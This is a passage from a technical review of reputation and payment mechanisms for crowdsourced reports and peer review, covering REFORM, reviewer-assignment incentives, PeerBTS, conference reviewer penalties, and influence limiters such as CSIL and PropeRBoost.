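The other notion, qualitative fairness, applies to platforms that keep standings. If two reporters give the same answer at the same time, the one with the higher standing must have expected earnings at least as high as the other's. Kanaparthy gives the example of an instructor who asks two students to grade a third student's work. One always gives false grades to reduce the competition, and the other has always been honest, so the honest student deserves more for the same work. REFORM satisfies this notion almost by construction, because a higher standing means more second tries. But REFORM would not help the honest student in this example, whose only possible peer is the dishonest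 one. The definition also favors an established reporter over a newcomer who did the same work.

### What a second pairing is worth

The payment formula follows from one observation. After a mismatch, an RPTSC reporter loses α. With a second pairing, the reporter instead gets a fresh comparison, which pays α(q′/q − 1) on average. This is better than losing α by αq′/q. The reporter needs to miss first and then outrank the peer, which happens with probability r(1 − q′). So for k = 2, a large batch and β(t) = 1, the expected payment is

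α[q′/q − 1 + r(1 − q′)q′/q].

Here q and q′ both refer to the reporter's answer. With r = 0, this is the RPTSC payment. The table applies the formula to the photographs, in units of α.

| Reporter saw | Reporter says | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| A | B | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| B | B | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| B | A | −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| nothing | A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
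| nothing | B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Since r is the share of possible peers with a lower standing, it is the reporter's rank. A reporter in the middle has r = 0.5, and one at the top has r close to 1.

REFORM partly protects the honest reporter who saw B. The chance of a penalty falls from 60% to 48% for a reporter in the middle of the ranking, and to 36% for one at the top. More pairings reduce the chance further, but the process stops as soon as the reporter disagrees with a peer of higher standing. Even with unlimited pairings, the middle-ranked reporter would be penalized 43% of the time.

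### The effect on effort

The table shows a cost, because reporters who never looked at the photographs now earn money. Averaged over all answers, the second pairing adds αrΣq′(1 − q′) to the honest reporter's payment and αrΣq(1 − q) to that of a random reporter who draws answers from the base rates. If both have the same r, the gap between them changes by

αrΣ[q′(1 − q′) − q(1 − q)].

The term q′(1 − q′) is the chance of missing once and then matching. Reporters who nearly always match rarely need a second try, while random reporters miss often and so use it often.

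With three equally common answers and honest reporters who are right 90% of the time, two honest reporters match with probability 0.815, and the gap shrinks by 0.21αr. This loss is modest compared with the gap of 1.45α under RPTSC. On the photographs, the gap grows slightly, by 0.05αr, because a reporter who saw B often fails to match and still has a decent chance of matching the next time.

An honest reporter and a random one should not have the same r, since a standing is meant to separate them. In the three-answer case, the second pairing widens the gap between them if the random reporter outranks peers less than about two-thirds as often as the honest one does. On the photographs, TERM ranks an honest reporter above a random one about three-quarters of the time. So if everyone else is honest, a random reporter has an r of about 0.25 and gains 0.08α, while an average honest reporter gains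 0.18α.

But a reporter who doesn't look has no reason to draw answers from the base rates. RPTSC pays every blind answer zero on average, so the choice of answer doesn't matter. Under REFORM, a blind answer earns αr(1 − q), which is highest for the rarest answer. Someone who calls every photograph objectionable earns 0.8αr by the formula, while honest work earns (0.25 + 0.37r)α. For r above 0.58, the blind strategy earns more even if looking takes no effort.

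### When a high standing makes lying pay

The same thing happens to reporters who do look. With a single pairing, a reporter who saw A earns more by telling the truth. With a second pairing, that advantage shrinks as r rises, and above about r = 0.65 the reporter earns more by saying B. At the top of the ranking, saying B earns 0.39α and saying A only 0.22α.

A second try helps most when a report is likely to miss. A true report of A matches 85% of the time, so it rarely needs a second try, and a match earns only 0.25α. A false report of B misses 85% of the time, and then gets another chance to earn 4α. Since r is a rank, about 35% of reporters could gain from such a false report.

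However, the formula overstates the problem because it treats the two peers' answers as independent. Both peers look at the same photograph, so the first answer is evidence about the second. Suppose, as before, that half of the photographs contain an offensive detail that 40% of reporters notice. A reporter who saw nothing offensive says B anyway, and the first peer says A. Two people have now noticed nothing, so the chance that the next peer says B falls from 15% to 11%.

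The formula is also inconsistent. Someone who looks at each photograph and then says B regardless should earn as much as someone who says B without looking, but at r = 1 the formula gives the first 0.75α on average and the second 0.80α.

With the correct probabilities, both earn 0.60α. A reporter at the top who saw A then gets 0.20α for lying and 0.175α for the truth, and lying earns more only above r = 0.93. This cuts the share of reporters with a reason to lie from about 35% to about 7%, but the incentive to make an effort is still weaker even well below r = 0.93. Before subtracting the cost of looking, honest work earns (0.25 − 0.27r)α more than always reporting B. For a reporter in the middle of the ranking to prefer honest work, α must be almost nine times the cost of looking, compared with four times under RPTSC.

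### What the equilibrium theorem covers

Kanaparthy and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, working and reporting honestly and early is a strict equilibrium in REFORM with RPTSC. The photograph example violates both conditions, so it does not contradict the theorem.

The condition about truth, which they call B2, limits how uneven the base rates can be:

q(x)/q(y) ≥ Δ for any answer x that the reporter sees and any other answer y.

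Δ is the smallest number for which q′(y|x)/q(y) is less than Δ · q′(x|x)/q(x). For a reporter who saw A, Δ is 0.75/1.0625, or about 0.71. This exceeds the ratio of the rarer base rate to the more common one, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so B2 fails. For tasks with two answers, B2 is strong enough to make lying unprofitable, but it is demanding. With base rates of 0.8 and 0.2, someone who saw A must expect a peer to agree at least 94% of the time. Plain RPTSC needs no such limit, only a large enough batch if there are more than two answers.

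No task with two possible answers satisfies the condition about effort, which requires honest work to earn, on average, at least α more than the extra cost of the effort. With two answers, the average payment for honest work can't exceed α, even if honest reporters always agree with each other, so raising α doesn't help.

The proof that honesty earns more than lying also has a gap. Kanaparthy and colleagues assume this conclusion and derive from it a "noticeably obvious result," that q′ − q is greater than −r. Deriving a true result from an assumption proves the assumption only if every step also works backward. In the photograph example, the result holds for a reporter who saw A, since 0.05 is greater than −r. But by their own formula, honesty earns less than lying for any r above 0.65.

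Kanaparthy's thesis drops both conditions and claims that the equilibrium holds under the RPTSC conditions alone. But the photograph example meets those conditions if α is large enough, and a high-ranked reporter still gains by deviating. One step in the thesis's proof about effort also requires rΣq′(1 − q′) to be greater than 1, which is impossible with four answers or fewer because each term q′(1 − q′) is at most ¼.

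A narrower theorem is probably true. If the possible answers are about equally common, honest reporters agree often, and random reporters have clearly lower standings, a second pairing is unlikely to tempt anyone to misreport. Before using REFORM, a platform can check from its own data whether the answers are about equally common. If one answer is much rarer than the others, the platform should use averaging instead.

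### The simulation

Kanaparthy and colleagues tested REFORM only in a simulation. They ran 200 rounds with 50 tasks and 750 reporters, who each answered one task per round. 60% of the reporters were honest and right at least 90% of the time, and the other 40% picked one of the three possible answers at random. The researchers left out the time factor and tried k = 2, 4 and 8, with α set to 10 for RPTSC and 11 for REFORM.

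Honest reporters earned clearly more under REFORM, and their payments moved closer to the best payment as k increased. Random reporters earned almost the same as before. The researchers report a γ of 0.09 for REFORM and 0.05 for RPTSC, using the original definition, in which a larger γ is fairer. They also report that REFORM's budget was about 5% higher at k = 2.

The direction of these results is plausible, but the numbers don't fit the setup well. A γ of 0.05 means that honest reporters fell short of the best payment by 20 on average. With three answers and α = 10, the best payment averages 20, so honest reporters would have earned about nothing under RPTSC. If the three answers are equally common, the researchers' own formula gives RPTSC a γ of at least 0.09. The small budget increase is also surprising, because with r at one half, the payment formula raises an honest reporter's average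 by about 40%, from 0.87α to 1.22α. The budget may include a fixed amount for each report, which would make the increase look smaller.

Kanaparthy's thesis repeats the simulation with α = 10 for both rules and the newer definition of γ, in which smaller is fairer. γ is 0.23 for REFORM and 0.40 for RPTSC, so honest reporters earn about 77% of the best payment under REFORM and 60% under RPTSC. REFORM's advantage also appears when 50% or 70% of the reporters are honest. As the number of pairings k increases, payments to honest reporters level off at around k = 5, but the budget keeps growing and reaches twice RPTSC's by k = 18. A platform that wants the benefit should therefore use only a few pairings.

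The simulation is a favorable case for REFORM. Random reporters match a peer only a third of the time, while honest ones match about 62% of the time or more, so almost any reputation score can tell them apart. On the photographs, the corresponding figures are 68% and 76%. The simulated reporters also never change their strategy, and none of them lies after looking, so the simulation cannot show whether REFORM would tempt people to lie after looking or to start giving the rarest answer once they have a high standing.

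### Treating the ranking as fixed

The theorem treats r as a fixed belief that doesn't depend on what the reporter does. Kanaparthy and colleagues argue that random reporters lose their standing and therefore don't get second pairings, but the theorem's model doesn't include this. In reality, a reporter's rank depends on their earlier answers and, because step 1 updates the standing before the comparison, partly on the answer the platform is about to pay for.

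The fixed r understates REFORM's usefulness in one respect. In the simulated population, if honest reporters are right 90% of the time, about 70% of an honest reporter's mismatches are with random reporters. These peers usually have a low standing, so the honest reporter outranks the peer more often after a mismatch than in general. Honest reporters therefore tend to get the second chance when the first pairing was bad luck.

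Treating r as fixed also leaves out a reason to be honest. On the photographs, a reporter who saw A averages a rescaled TERM score of 0.21 for saying A and 0.15 for saying B, so lying tends to lower the standing that brings second pairings later. A reporter in the middle of the ranking passes or falls behind many others with each score, while one far above the rest barely changes rank after one bad round. This deterrent is therefore probably weakest at the top, where the formula gives the most reason to lie.

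Newcomers are probably the people most likely to leave after an unlucky penalty, because they haven't yet seen that honest work pays on average. But TERM as printed starts them at the lowest possible standing, so they outrank almost nobody and get almost no second pairings. Averaging over several peers would protect them starting with their first task.

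## Can reviewers be rewarded with better reviews of their own work?

Peer reviewers are rarely paid, but most are also authors who need reviews of their own work. Xiao and colleagues use this need as an incentive. Their platform keeps a rating of each person's review quality and assigns better reviewers to people with higher ratings. The scheme could apply to students who grade each other's homework or to scientists who review each other's manuscripts. This section uses "paper" for both homework and manuscripts.

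### The model

In each round, everyone submits a paper and reviews someone else's. Participants know their own standing and see an anonymous list of everyone's standings. Each reviewer chooses how much effort to make. More effort produces a better review, but some people write better reviews than others with the same effort, and each extra bit of effort is more burdensome than the last. Authors benefit from better reviews, with diminishing returns. Each author reports the quality of the review to the platform, which moves the reviewer's standing toward the reported quality with step size μ. The platform never learns people's abilities, how burdensome they find effort, or how much they benefit from reviews.

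Participants care about benefits minus costs over many rounds, with future rounds discounted by δ. They can't calculate the best plan exactly, because they would have to predict what everyone else will do. Xiao and colleagues therefore assume a simple forecast. Participants estimate the benefit of their next review as if nobody else's standing changed and every standing were accurate. They multiply this by a number α, which expresses their faith in the system, and add a constant that they adjust until the forecast comes true. They then choose the effort e that maximizes

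δ · α · (expected benefit next round) − (1 − δ) · M · c(e)

where M is the number of reviews they expect to write and c(e) is the cost of one.

If a person's standing has no influence on who reviews their own paper, effort only lowers their payoff in the model, so their best choice is to make none. Everyone does the same, and all standings fall to zero. This happens when the platform assigns reviewers only once or at random, or when it uses standings to find good reviewers for difficult papers but ignores the author's standing. In practice, many people review out of duty or interest, which the model leaves out, so they make some effort even though the platform gives them no reason to.

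### Which assignment rules work

Xiao and colleagues give two conditions for a good rule:

- A person's expected benefit rises with their standing, but more and more slowly.
- The number of reviews that a person can expect to write is fixed, whatever their standing.

If both hold and μ is small enough, the system settles into an equilibrium from any starting point. Nobody there gains by changing their effort, and each standing equals the true quality of that person's reviews. There can be several equilibria, and the theorem doesn't guarantee high effort in the one the system reaches.

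Under their baseline rule, people with the same standing review each other. Anyone else gets a reviewer from the next rank up or down, and is more likely to get the one whose standing is closer to their own. The person at the top gets the second-best reviewer, and the person at the bottom sometimes gets no review. The table applies the rule to three people.

| Author | Standing | Who reviews their paper | Average review quality received | Reviews to write, on average |
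|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | Ben | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.6 | Ana or Cal, half the time each | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Cal | 0.3 | Ben half the time, otherwise nobody | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Except at the top, people on average receive reviews as good as the ones they write. Suppose Ben skips the work for one round and μ is 0.3. His standing falls to 0.42, and his chance of getting Ana as his reviewer drops from 50% to 20%. If he instead writes a review as good as Ana's, his standing rises to 0.69 and his chance of getting her rises to 65%.

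Ben also writes three times as many reviews as the others, which breaks the second condition. Xiao and colleagues' simulation uses δ = 0.8, a cost of e² for effort e, and a benefit of 2q − q² from a review of quality q. With these figures, and assuming that α = 1 and quality equals effort, Ben's best choice is a quality of 0.48 if he writes one review, but only 0.32 if he writes 1.5. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has at least one equally capable counterpart, so that the two have the same standing and review each other.

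### The starting standing and the forecast

If the three people are equally capable and all start at 0.9, with the same figures as before, they gradually settle at 0.75. If they all start at 0.5, they stay there forever, although each would be willing to do better. The first to rise above the others would be at the top and have more work, but would still get a reviewer of the same quality as before. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend starting people at a high standing, which conflicts with the advice to start newcomers low to discourage name changes.

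The level of 0.75 also depends on α, which Xiao and colleagues choose freely. An improvement in standing fades by a factor of 1 − μ each round. If the other standings stay put, a reviewer who adds up the future benefits correctly should use

α = (1 − δ) / (1 − δ(1 − μ)).

With δ = 0.8 and μ = 0.3, the correct α is about 0.45, and the three reviewers settle at 0.43 instead of 0.75. The correct α is never above 1, but the simulation's ten types of reviewers have values from 0.2 to 2.0, with the highest for the most capable types. The most important reviewers are therefore too optimistic, and the scheme probably produces less effort than the simulation suggests.

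Xiao and colleagues also try two variations on the rule. One raises everyone's chance of being assigned the better of their two possible reviewers, by an amount that grows with their standing. The other sometimes assigns a reviewer two ranks away. They prove that the first variation improves on the baseline with the right amount of extra reward, and that the second does so through extra punishment. In the simulation, total review quality was 1.29 under the baseline and zero when the platform ignored standings. The best extra reward raised it to 1.36, but rewards half and twice as large both gave 1.28. The harshest punishment raised it to 1.40, but everyone's total benefits minus costs fell from 1.44 to 1.35. Raising μ from 0.1 to 0.3 also improved the reviews, but at 0.5 some standings kept swinging back and forth.

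### Who judges the reviews?

The model assumes that every author wants a better review. This is plausible for a student who wants feedback or a scientist with a strong manuscript. But an author who knows their paper is weak may prefer a careless reviewer who misses the problems, so a better review would punish them.

The assumption that authors report review quality accurately is even weaker, except in courses that post the correct answers. Authors gain nothing by being accurate, and they may resent a reviewer who recommended rejection.

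Random errors that average out leave the incentive almost unchanged, because under the baseline rule the expected benefit rises in a straight line between neighboring standings. Bias does more harm. If a reviewer's reviews are worth 0.75, half of them are negative, and authors mark down negative reviews by 0.3, the reviewer's standing settles at 0.6, the same as that of someone who writes worse reviews but praises every paper.

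*Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026), a design for a journal without fees, relies on this kind of report. After each decision, authors rate how helpful the reviews were. A rating of 5 adds three points to the reviewer's reputation, a rating of 1 or 2 subtracts five, and reviewers with a low reputation get fewer invitations. If authors always gave a 5 for a favorable review and a 1 for an unfavorable one, reviewers would have to be favorable at least 62.5% of the time to keep their reputation from falling. An editor can also flag a careless review, which subtracts 20 points. The flag is probably the better signal because the editor has no stake in the paper.

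A platform could instead compare reviewers with each other, but this is hard with two or three reviews per paper. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) points out that, without a correct answer, it is hard to tell a low-effort review from ordinary disagreement. Peer grading has the same problem. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* cites a 2021 finding by Burrell and Schoenebeck that standard peer-prediction payments don't accurately reflect graders' effort in realistic simulated data.

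Repeated rounds can also help reviewers cheat. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models strangers who meet on social media, ask to review each other's conference papers and trade inflated scores. In a single round the deal should fail, because writing the inflated review brings the reviewer no benefit. It can survive if deadlines recur and the group remembers who kept their promises, which in effect gives each member a reputation within the group.

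### Rewarding reviewers with acceptance

A conference could also reward reviewers by accepting their papers. *PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) considers a conference whose authors review each other and which accepts the k best papers. If the conference averages the scores, reviewers can improve their own chances by giving everyone else zero. Designers prevent this with strategyproof rules, under which reviewers can't improve their own chances by misreporting. But these rules also give reviewers no reason to read the papers.

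Lyon and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if reviewers submit only their evaluations and the rule treats everyone alike. A strategyproof rule can't reward effort, because a careful evaluation and a random one must leave the reviewer with the same chance. They extend the result to rules under which honesty is only an equilibrium, but that proof assumes reviewers' opinions are independent. Opinions of the same paper are usually related, and RPTSC uses this relation to reward honest work using only the reports. The theorem is therefore convincing for strategyproof rules but not for the weaker kind. The theorem doesn't conflict with Xiao and colleagues' scheme, which also uses authors' reports on their reviewers.

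PeerBTS asks reviewers whether they approve of a paper and also to predict what share of its reviewers will approve. A scoring rule, the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, compares both answers with those of the paper's other reviewers. The conference fills most places by an existing strategyproof method and a few by a lottery in which a reviewer's better score gives their own paper a better chance. If the lottery draws a paper that the conference has already accepted, that place stays empty. If the place went to the next paper in line, reviewers could misreport to get a rival's paper accepted on merit and so remove it from the lottery. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if reviewers start from the same beliefs and each paper has at least three reviewers.

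The reward for reading a paper is small. Lyon and colleagues give an example in which 20% of reviewers approve of a typical paper. Predicting 20% earns an average score of 0.84, against 0.75 for predicting 50%, but anyone who knows the usual approval rate can predict 20% without reading. If reading shows which papers will get 60% approval (a fifth of them) and which will get 10%, the average score rises only from 0.84 to 0.88.

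In simulations, the conference accepted fewer of the best papers as the lottery's share grew, so Lyon and colleagues recommend a small lottery. The best predictors in the simulations earned about 20% more than poor ones. With one place and 60 reviewers, that advantage raises a reviewer's chance from about 1.7% to 2%, which seems too little to make anyone read more carefully.

A workshop with 53 submissions and 60 reviewers tested the predictions but not the lottery. Reviewers wrote short assessments of six random papers and predicted each paper's average final score. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.69 on a five-point scale. Lyon and colleagues conclude that reviewers can predict well enough for the method to work. But scores often cluster near the middle, so reviewers might have done nearly as well by predicting the usual average for every paper, a comparison they don't make.

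They also criticize earlier proposals for rewarding agreement, including one by Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021) that ties paper submission to reviewing. But they concede that their own lottery rewards conformity.

### Staking a reputation on a review

Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, argues that people's assessments of others should be open to assessment, so that accurate ones raise the reviewer's reputation and unfounded ones lower it. MagMell, Prost's design for an open network where scientists publish first and receive reviews afterward, exists only as a specification and simulations.

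A reviewer endorses or criticizes a paper and stakes some reputation on the verdict. The system records a forecast of how well the paper will do, then typically waits one to two years. The outcome depends on recognition, such as citations, from people outside the reviewer's community and on any attempts to replicate the work. If a paper beats its forecast by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, an endorser who staked 10 points gets back 11.5 and a critic who staked 10 gets back 7.75. If it falls short by 0.5, the endorser gets back 8.5 and the critic 11.5. With outcomes of this size, a critic has to be right more than 60% of the time to gain.

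This replaces the author's possibly resentful report with evidence from uninvolved people, and a reviewer who spots an overlooked flaw can gain from it. But in Prost's simulations the system rarely settled criticism, because few people read criticized papers. When criticism isn't settled, the system returns the stake, and the critic gains nothing for the work. The long wait also discourages reviewers. If they value reputation 0.1% less for each week of delay, an endorsement that takes a year to settle is worthwhile only if they expect the paper to beat its forecast by about 0.18. Prost proves that a single reviewer who doesn't mind risk benefits from giving informed verdicts, but not that honest reviewing is an equilibrium for everyone.

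MagMell keeps separate scores for authors and reviewers. Prost argues that if the accuracy of authors' reviews counted toward their rank as authors, excellent authors who are average reviewers would protect their rank by not reviewing. Conferences that link the two usually avoid this problem by making reviewing compulsory.

### Proven graders in courses

Peer-grading systems have an advantage over scientific reviewing because teaching staff can check some of the work. Mechanical TA, a system for university courses, starts students in a supervised group, where teaching assistants evaluate their reviews. Students who review well enough move to an independent group, where the assistants only spot-check their reviews. The spot checks give these students a reason to keep putting in effort.

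CrowdGrader gives more weight to students whose grading has been accurate, as judged against the other grades, and counts the quality of their grading toward their course grade. The weights improve the combined grade, but only the effect on their course grade gives students a reason to put effort into grading. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* notes that researchers have mostly developed statistical methods for combining grades separately from incentives for effort.

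### What conferences did in 2025 and 2026

Large AI conferences now punish bad reviewers by rejecting their papers or barring them from submitting new ones. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) reports that the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers in 2025 that it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors included "highly irresponsible" reviewers. The same year, ACL Rolling Review, which organizes reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, began barring such reviewers from submitting papers in the next cycle.

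These rules target visible neglect. CVPR's 2026 guidelines list very short reviews without technical content, generic comments, factual errors that show superficial reading, and reviews written with substantial help from a language model. They exempt reviewers who merely disagree with the others, which protects honest minority views but also means that the penalty catches few people. Zhong argues in *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) that rejection is too harsh for thoughtless reviews, which are far more common. Rules on language-model use are easier to enforce on a large scale. The machine learning conference ICML reports in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that it rejected 497 papers that year, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken such rules when reviewing.

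Like Xiao and colleagues, some conferences use access to reviews as an incentive. In 2025, NeurIPS announced that it would delay releasing reviews to authors who were late with their own. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026*, unresponsive reviewers who miss the deadline can't see the reviews of their papers. Both rules depend on punctuality, which a conference can observe, while Xiao and colleagues' scheme depends on the quality of the reviews.

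Most of these penalties last no more than one cycle, so they don't yet amount to a reputation. The CVPR 2026 chairs planned to go further by privately sharing statistics on the quality and timeliness of each reviewer's reviews with the chairs of related conferences. The statistics would come with the reviewer's identifier on OpenReview, the platform that many AI conferences use for reviewing. ACL Rolling Review also lists a "reviewer history" feature that OpenReview is developing. Such records, including any mistakes by chairs, could follow a reviewer from one conference to the next.

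ACL Rolling Review now makes the right to a review depend on contributing reviewers. It received 17,087 submissions in May 2026 and had 10,636 reviewers. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), which applies from October, requires each submission to name a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair. One person can support at most two submissions, and the rest enter a lottery for any spare capacity. People qualify mainly through their publications, though those with an excellent reviewing record can apply for an exception. The policy therefore rewards labs for supplying reviewers much more than for reviewing well.

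Zhong proposes OpenReview Points, a currency that reviewers could earn at one conference and spend at another. In an illustrative price list, an ordinary review earns one point and recognition as an outstanding reviewer earns three more. An author could spend 50 points to request an additional expert reviewer for a disputed paper. This is a direct way to buy a better review, but it would take 50 ordinary reviews or 13 outstanding ones. Zhong has no experimental results and doubts that simulations would add much.

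Reviewers could also lose points if almost all the other reviewers of the same paper judge their review to be bad and the chair confirms it. This would catch many thoughtless reviews, but it could also penalize a reviewer who noticed what the others missed, even though reviewers can appeal. Points also differ from a reputation score because people spend them. An author who has just spent points on an extra reviewer may have the same balance as a newcomer, so the balance is a poor guide to how well someone reviews.

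## How can a standing scale a reporter's pay or influence?

A platform can also use a reporter's standing as a multiplier that sets how far a report moves the published result or what fraction of the normal payment it earns. The danger in both cases is that a reporter builds up a high standing and then misuses it. Some designs guarantee a limit on the total damage, whatever the reporter does, by using ideas from online learning, the study of how to weigh advisers of unknown quality.

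### Why a cutoff fails

The simplest way to use a standing is to set a cutoff and discard reports from anyone below it. Radanovic and Faltings (2016), in *Limiting the Influence of Low Quality Information in Community Sensing*, show how a dishonest reporter can get around such a cutoff. Suppose a city maps its air pollution with a few accurate sensors of its own and many cheap private ones. A factory owner installs some of the cheap sensors to hide the factory's pollution. The owner lets each sensor report correctly while its standing is below the cutoff and makes it report clean air while its standing is above, so the city discards every true reading and uses every false one. Since the true readings keep restoring the standing, the damage grows for as long as the city runs the system.

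### The influence limiter

Recommender systems had the same problem earlier. They predict what a customer will like from other people's ratings, so sellers have a reason to buy ratings. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarize their solution from 2007, the influence limiter. It gives each rater a balance ρ, which starts at a small positive number. Radanovic (2016), in *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information*, restates the algorithm in general terms. Applied to ratings, it has four steps:

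1. The system computes its prediction for the customer with and without the new rating.
2. It publishes a blend of the two, giving the new prediction the weight w and the old one 1 − w. The weight equals ρ, or 1 if ρ is above 1.
3. The customer later rates the item. The rater's score, between −1 and 1, is the improvement that their rating would have made at full weight.
4. The system adds w · score to ρ.

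A rater with a balance of 0.3 has a weight of 0.3, so they can lose at most 0.3. The balance never falls below zero, and a rater's net damage can't exceed the starting balance. If an attacker can create n identities and the system can tolerate total damage of c, each identity should start with c/n. With a starting balance of 0.01, 100 fake raters can together do no more damage than one worst-case rating. The limit holds even if most raters are dishonest.

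The cap applies to net damage, so a rater who has improved predictions by 20 points in total can later worsen them by the same amount. Resnick and Sami accept this because a net cap lets good raters gain influence over time, which a fixed limit on every rating would prevent.

Honest newcomers have little influence at first. If an honest rater earns a score of 0.1 on every item, their balance grows by 10% per item and takes 49 items to rise from 0.01 to 1, where their ratings count in full. Over those items, the system loses about 3.8 of the 4.9 points the rater could have contributed. Halving the starting balance halves the possible damage and adds only seven items to the wait. In general, the loss per honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c.

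Resnick and Sami also prove that no system with the same protection can do fundamentally better. An attacker can submit random ratings, and a system needs ratings on many items to tell the attacker from an informed person. Until it can, any limit on the attacker must also apply to the informed person. So a system can't be both useful and safe against an attacker with unlimited identities. The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker who knows how the system computes predictions could submit a rating that does no immediate harm but distorts later predictions.

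*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* instead gives each honest user a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of users. Users repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another, and a user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of dealings. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share the system.

### Limiting the influence of sensors

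The influence limiter doesn't transfer easily to the pollution map. The city would have to compute a separate map for every combination of earlier readings to weight each one properly. The third reading needs four maps, and 40 readings need about a trillion in total.

Radanovic and Faltings replace the blending with chance. Their Community Sensing Influence Limiter (CSIL) either adds a reading to the map in full or leaves it out, and the chance of adding it is

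σ = ρ / (1 + ρ).

This needs only one new map per reading. When one of the city's trusted sensors reports, CSIL scores each private sensor by how much its reading improved the map's prediction of the trusted measurement, or would have improved it, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then updates each standing:

new ρ = old ρ · (1 + ½ · score)

The cap on damage follows from a short calculation. Adding 1 to both sides of the update gives

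1 + new ρ = (1 + old ρ) · (1 + ½ · σ · score).

The product σ · score is the sensor's expected effect on the map in that round. Taking logarithms turns the product over all rounds into a sum, and ln(1 + x) is never more than x, so

½ · (total expected effect) ≥ ln(1 + final ρ) − ln(1 + ρ₀) > −ρ₀,

where ρ₀ is the starting standing. A sensor's total expected effect therefore can't fall below −2ρ₀. With ρ₀ = 0.1, that is −0.2 per sensor, however cleverly its owner times the lies.

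Even when a malicious sensor's damage is held to a small fraction of the full point that one reading can do, it can still cancel the work of about 100 honest readings. In the data that Radanovic and Faltings use, an honest reading improves the map by only about 0.002 on average.

The system loses more by ignoring honest newcomers than it does from malicious sensors. Radanovic and Faltings estimate that 30 malicious sensors can do at most 6 points of damage, but that CSIL may lose up to 104 points by ignoring ten honest ones while their standings are low. With their estimates, an honest sensor's standing grows by about 0.1% per hour, so it takes around 2,300 hours, or three months, before CSIL uses half of the sensor's readings. The expected loss is then about 5 points per sensor, nearly a third of what the sensor could contribute in the simulated eleven months.

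Radanovic replaces the ½ in the update with a step size η, which makes the cap ρ₀/η. When scores are noisy, the city may have to set η as low as an honest sensor's average score to be sure that the sensor gains standing. If that average is 0.002, the cap rises from 0.2 to 50.

The simulation used 40 private sensors and one trusted sensor, which moved every hour among 116 places in Strasbourg. Of the private sensors, 30 were malicious and followed one of four plans:

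- report honestly for 1,000 hours, then always report low pollution
- report honestly only while the standing is below 0.5
- report honestly for 1,000 hours, then follow the previous plan
- after 1,000 honest hours, lie only when pollution is high and the standing is at least 0.5

Radanovic and Faltings compared CSIL with a Beta average that had a cutoff of 0.5, testing both against four plans for the malicious sensors. The cutoff handled the sensors that switched to constant lying. Under the other three plans, the baseline's map stayed clearly worse than one made from honest sensors alone, and under two of them the average gap between the maps kept growing. With CSIL, the average gap came close to zero under all four plans. The comparison somewhat favors CSIL because the malicious sensors' threshold of 0.5 was the same as the baseline's cutoff, but CSIL's cap holds for any plan.

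However, CSIL rewards a sensor for improving the map, which is not quite the same as rewarding truthful reporting. If malicious sensors have made the map's values too low, a sensor can earn a better score by exaggerating than by reporting its true measurement. Radanovic and Faltings consider this desirable, and it probably is for the map, but the city could not use the individual readings as measurements.

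CSIL also depends on trusted sensors, and most crowdsourcing platforms have no equivalent. PropeRBoost, which Radanovic and Faltings also published in 2016, uses an estimate of the correct answer instead.

### How PropeRBoost scores a reporter

Platforms that pay for agreement can rarely charge workers, so their payments can't go below zero. Careless reporters therefore earn money on average, since their answers sometimes match. PropeRBoost addresses this by multiplying each reporter's payments by a pay scale σ that moves toward 1 for good reporters and toward 0 for poor ones.

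The theory covers tasks with two possible answers. A reporter's accuracy p is the chance that their answer is correct, and the platform chooses p_l, the lowest accuracy it will accept. The estimate of the correct answer is right with probability a, which must be above one half. (In the paper, Radanovic and Faltings call this probability q.)

A reporter's performance, as before, is 1 or 0 for agreeing or disagreeing with the estimate, minus the answer's base rate among the estimates. The platform can approximate this base rate by checking the estimate on a random task that the reporter did not answer. On average,

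performance = 2 · (1 − b) · (a − ½) · (p − ½).

Here b measures how unequal the two answers are. It is 0 if they are equally common and 0.04 if one is correct 60% of the time. Let m be the average performance of a reporter with accuracy p_l. In the score, (1 − k) · performance − k, the constant k is then m / (1 + m). (The paper writes α for k.) The score stays between −1 and 1, and its average is

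A · (p − p_l), with A = 2 · (1 − b) · (a − ½) / (1 + m).

The average score is therefore positive above the minimum accuracy, p_l, and negative below it. In Radanovic and Faltings's main simulation, p_l is 0.7, the estimate is right about 90% of the time, and the correct answers split 40 to 60. These values give m = 0.154, k = 0.133 and A = 0.67. A good reporter with accuracy 0.85 averages +0.100, and a careless one with accuracy 0.6 averages −0.067. Someone who always gives the more common answer without looking is also right 60% of the time, but averages −0.133.

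The platform tells reporters their pay scale before each bundle of tasks. It updates ρ with the bundle's average score afterward, so their answers affect their pay scale only from the next round. The normal payment can come from any rule that rewards honesty. If reporters choose only between good and poor work, it can be a fixed sum, because the threat of a lower σ provides the incentive.

### What the platform can lose to a careless reporter

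The formulas for ρ and σ are the same as in CSIL, and so is the argument for a cap. Whatever a reporter does, the expected sum of σ · (p − p_l) over all rounds is at least

−ρ₀ / (A · η).

Radanovic and Faltings call this sum the platform's gain. Pay for work above the minimum accuracy adds to the gain, and pay for work below it subtracts from the gain. With their settings, ρ₀ = 0.1 and η = 0.25, the total gain is never below −0.6.

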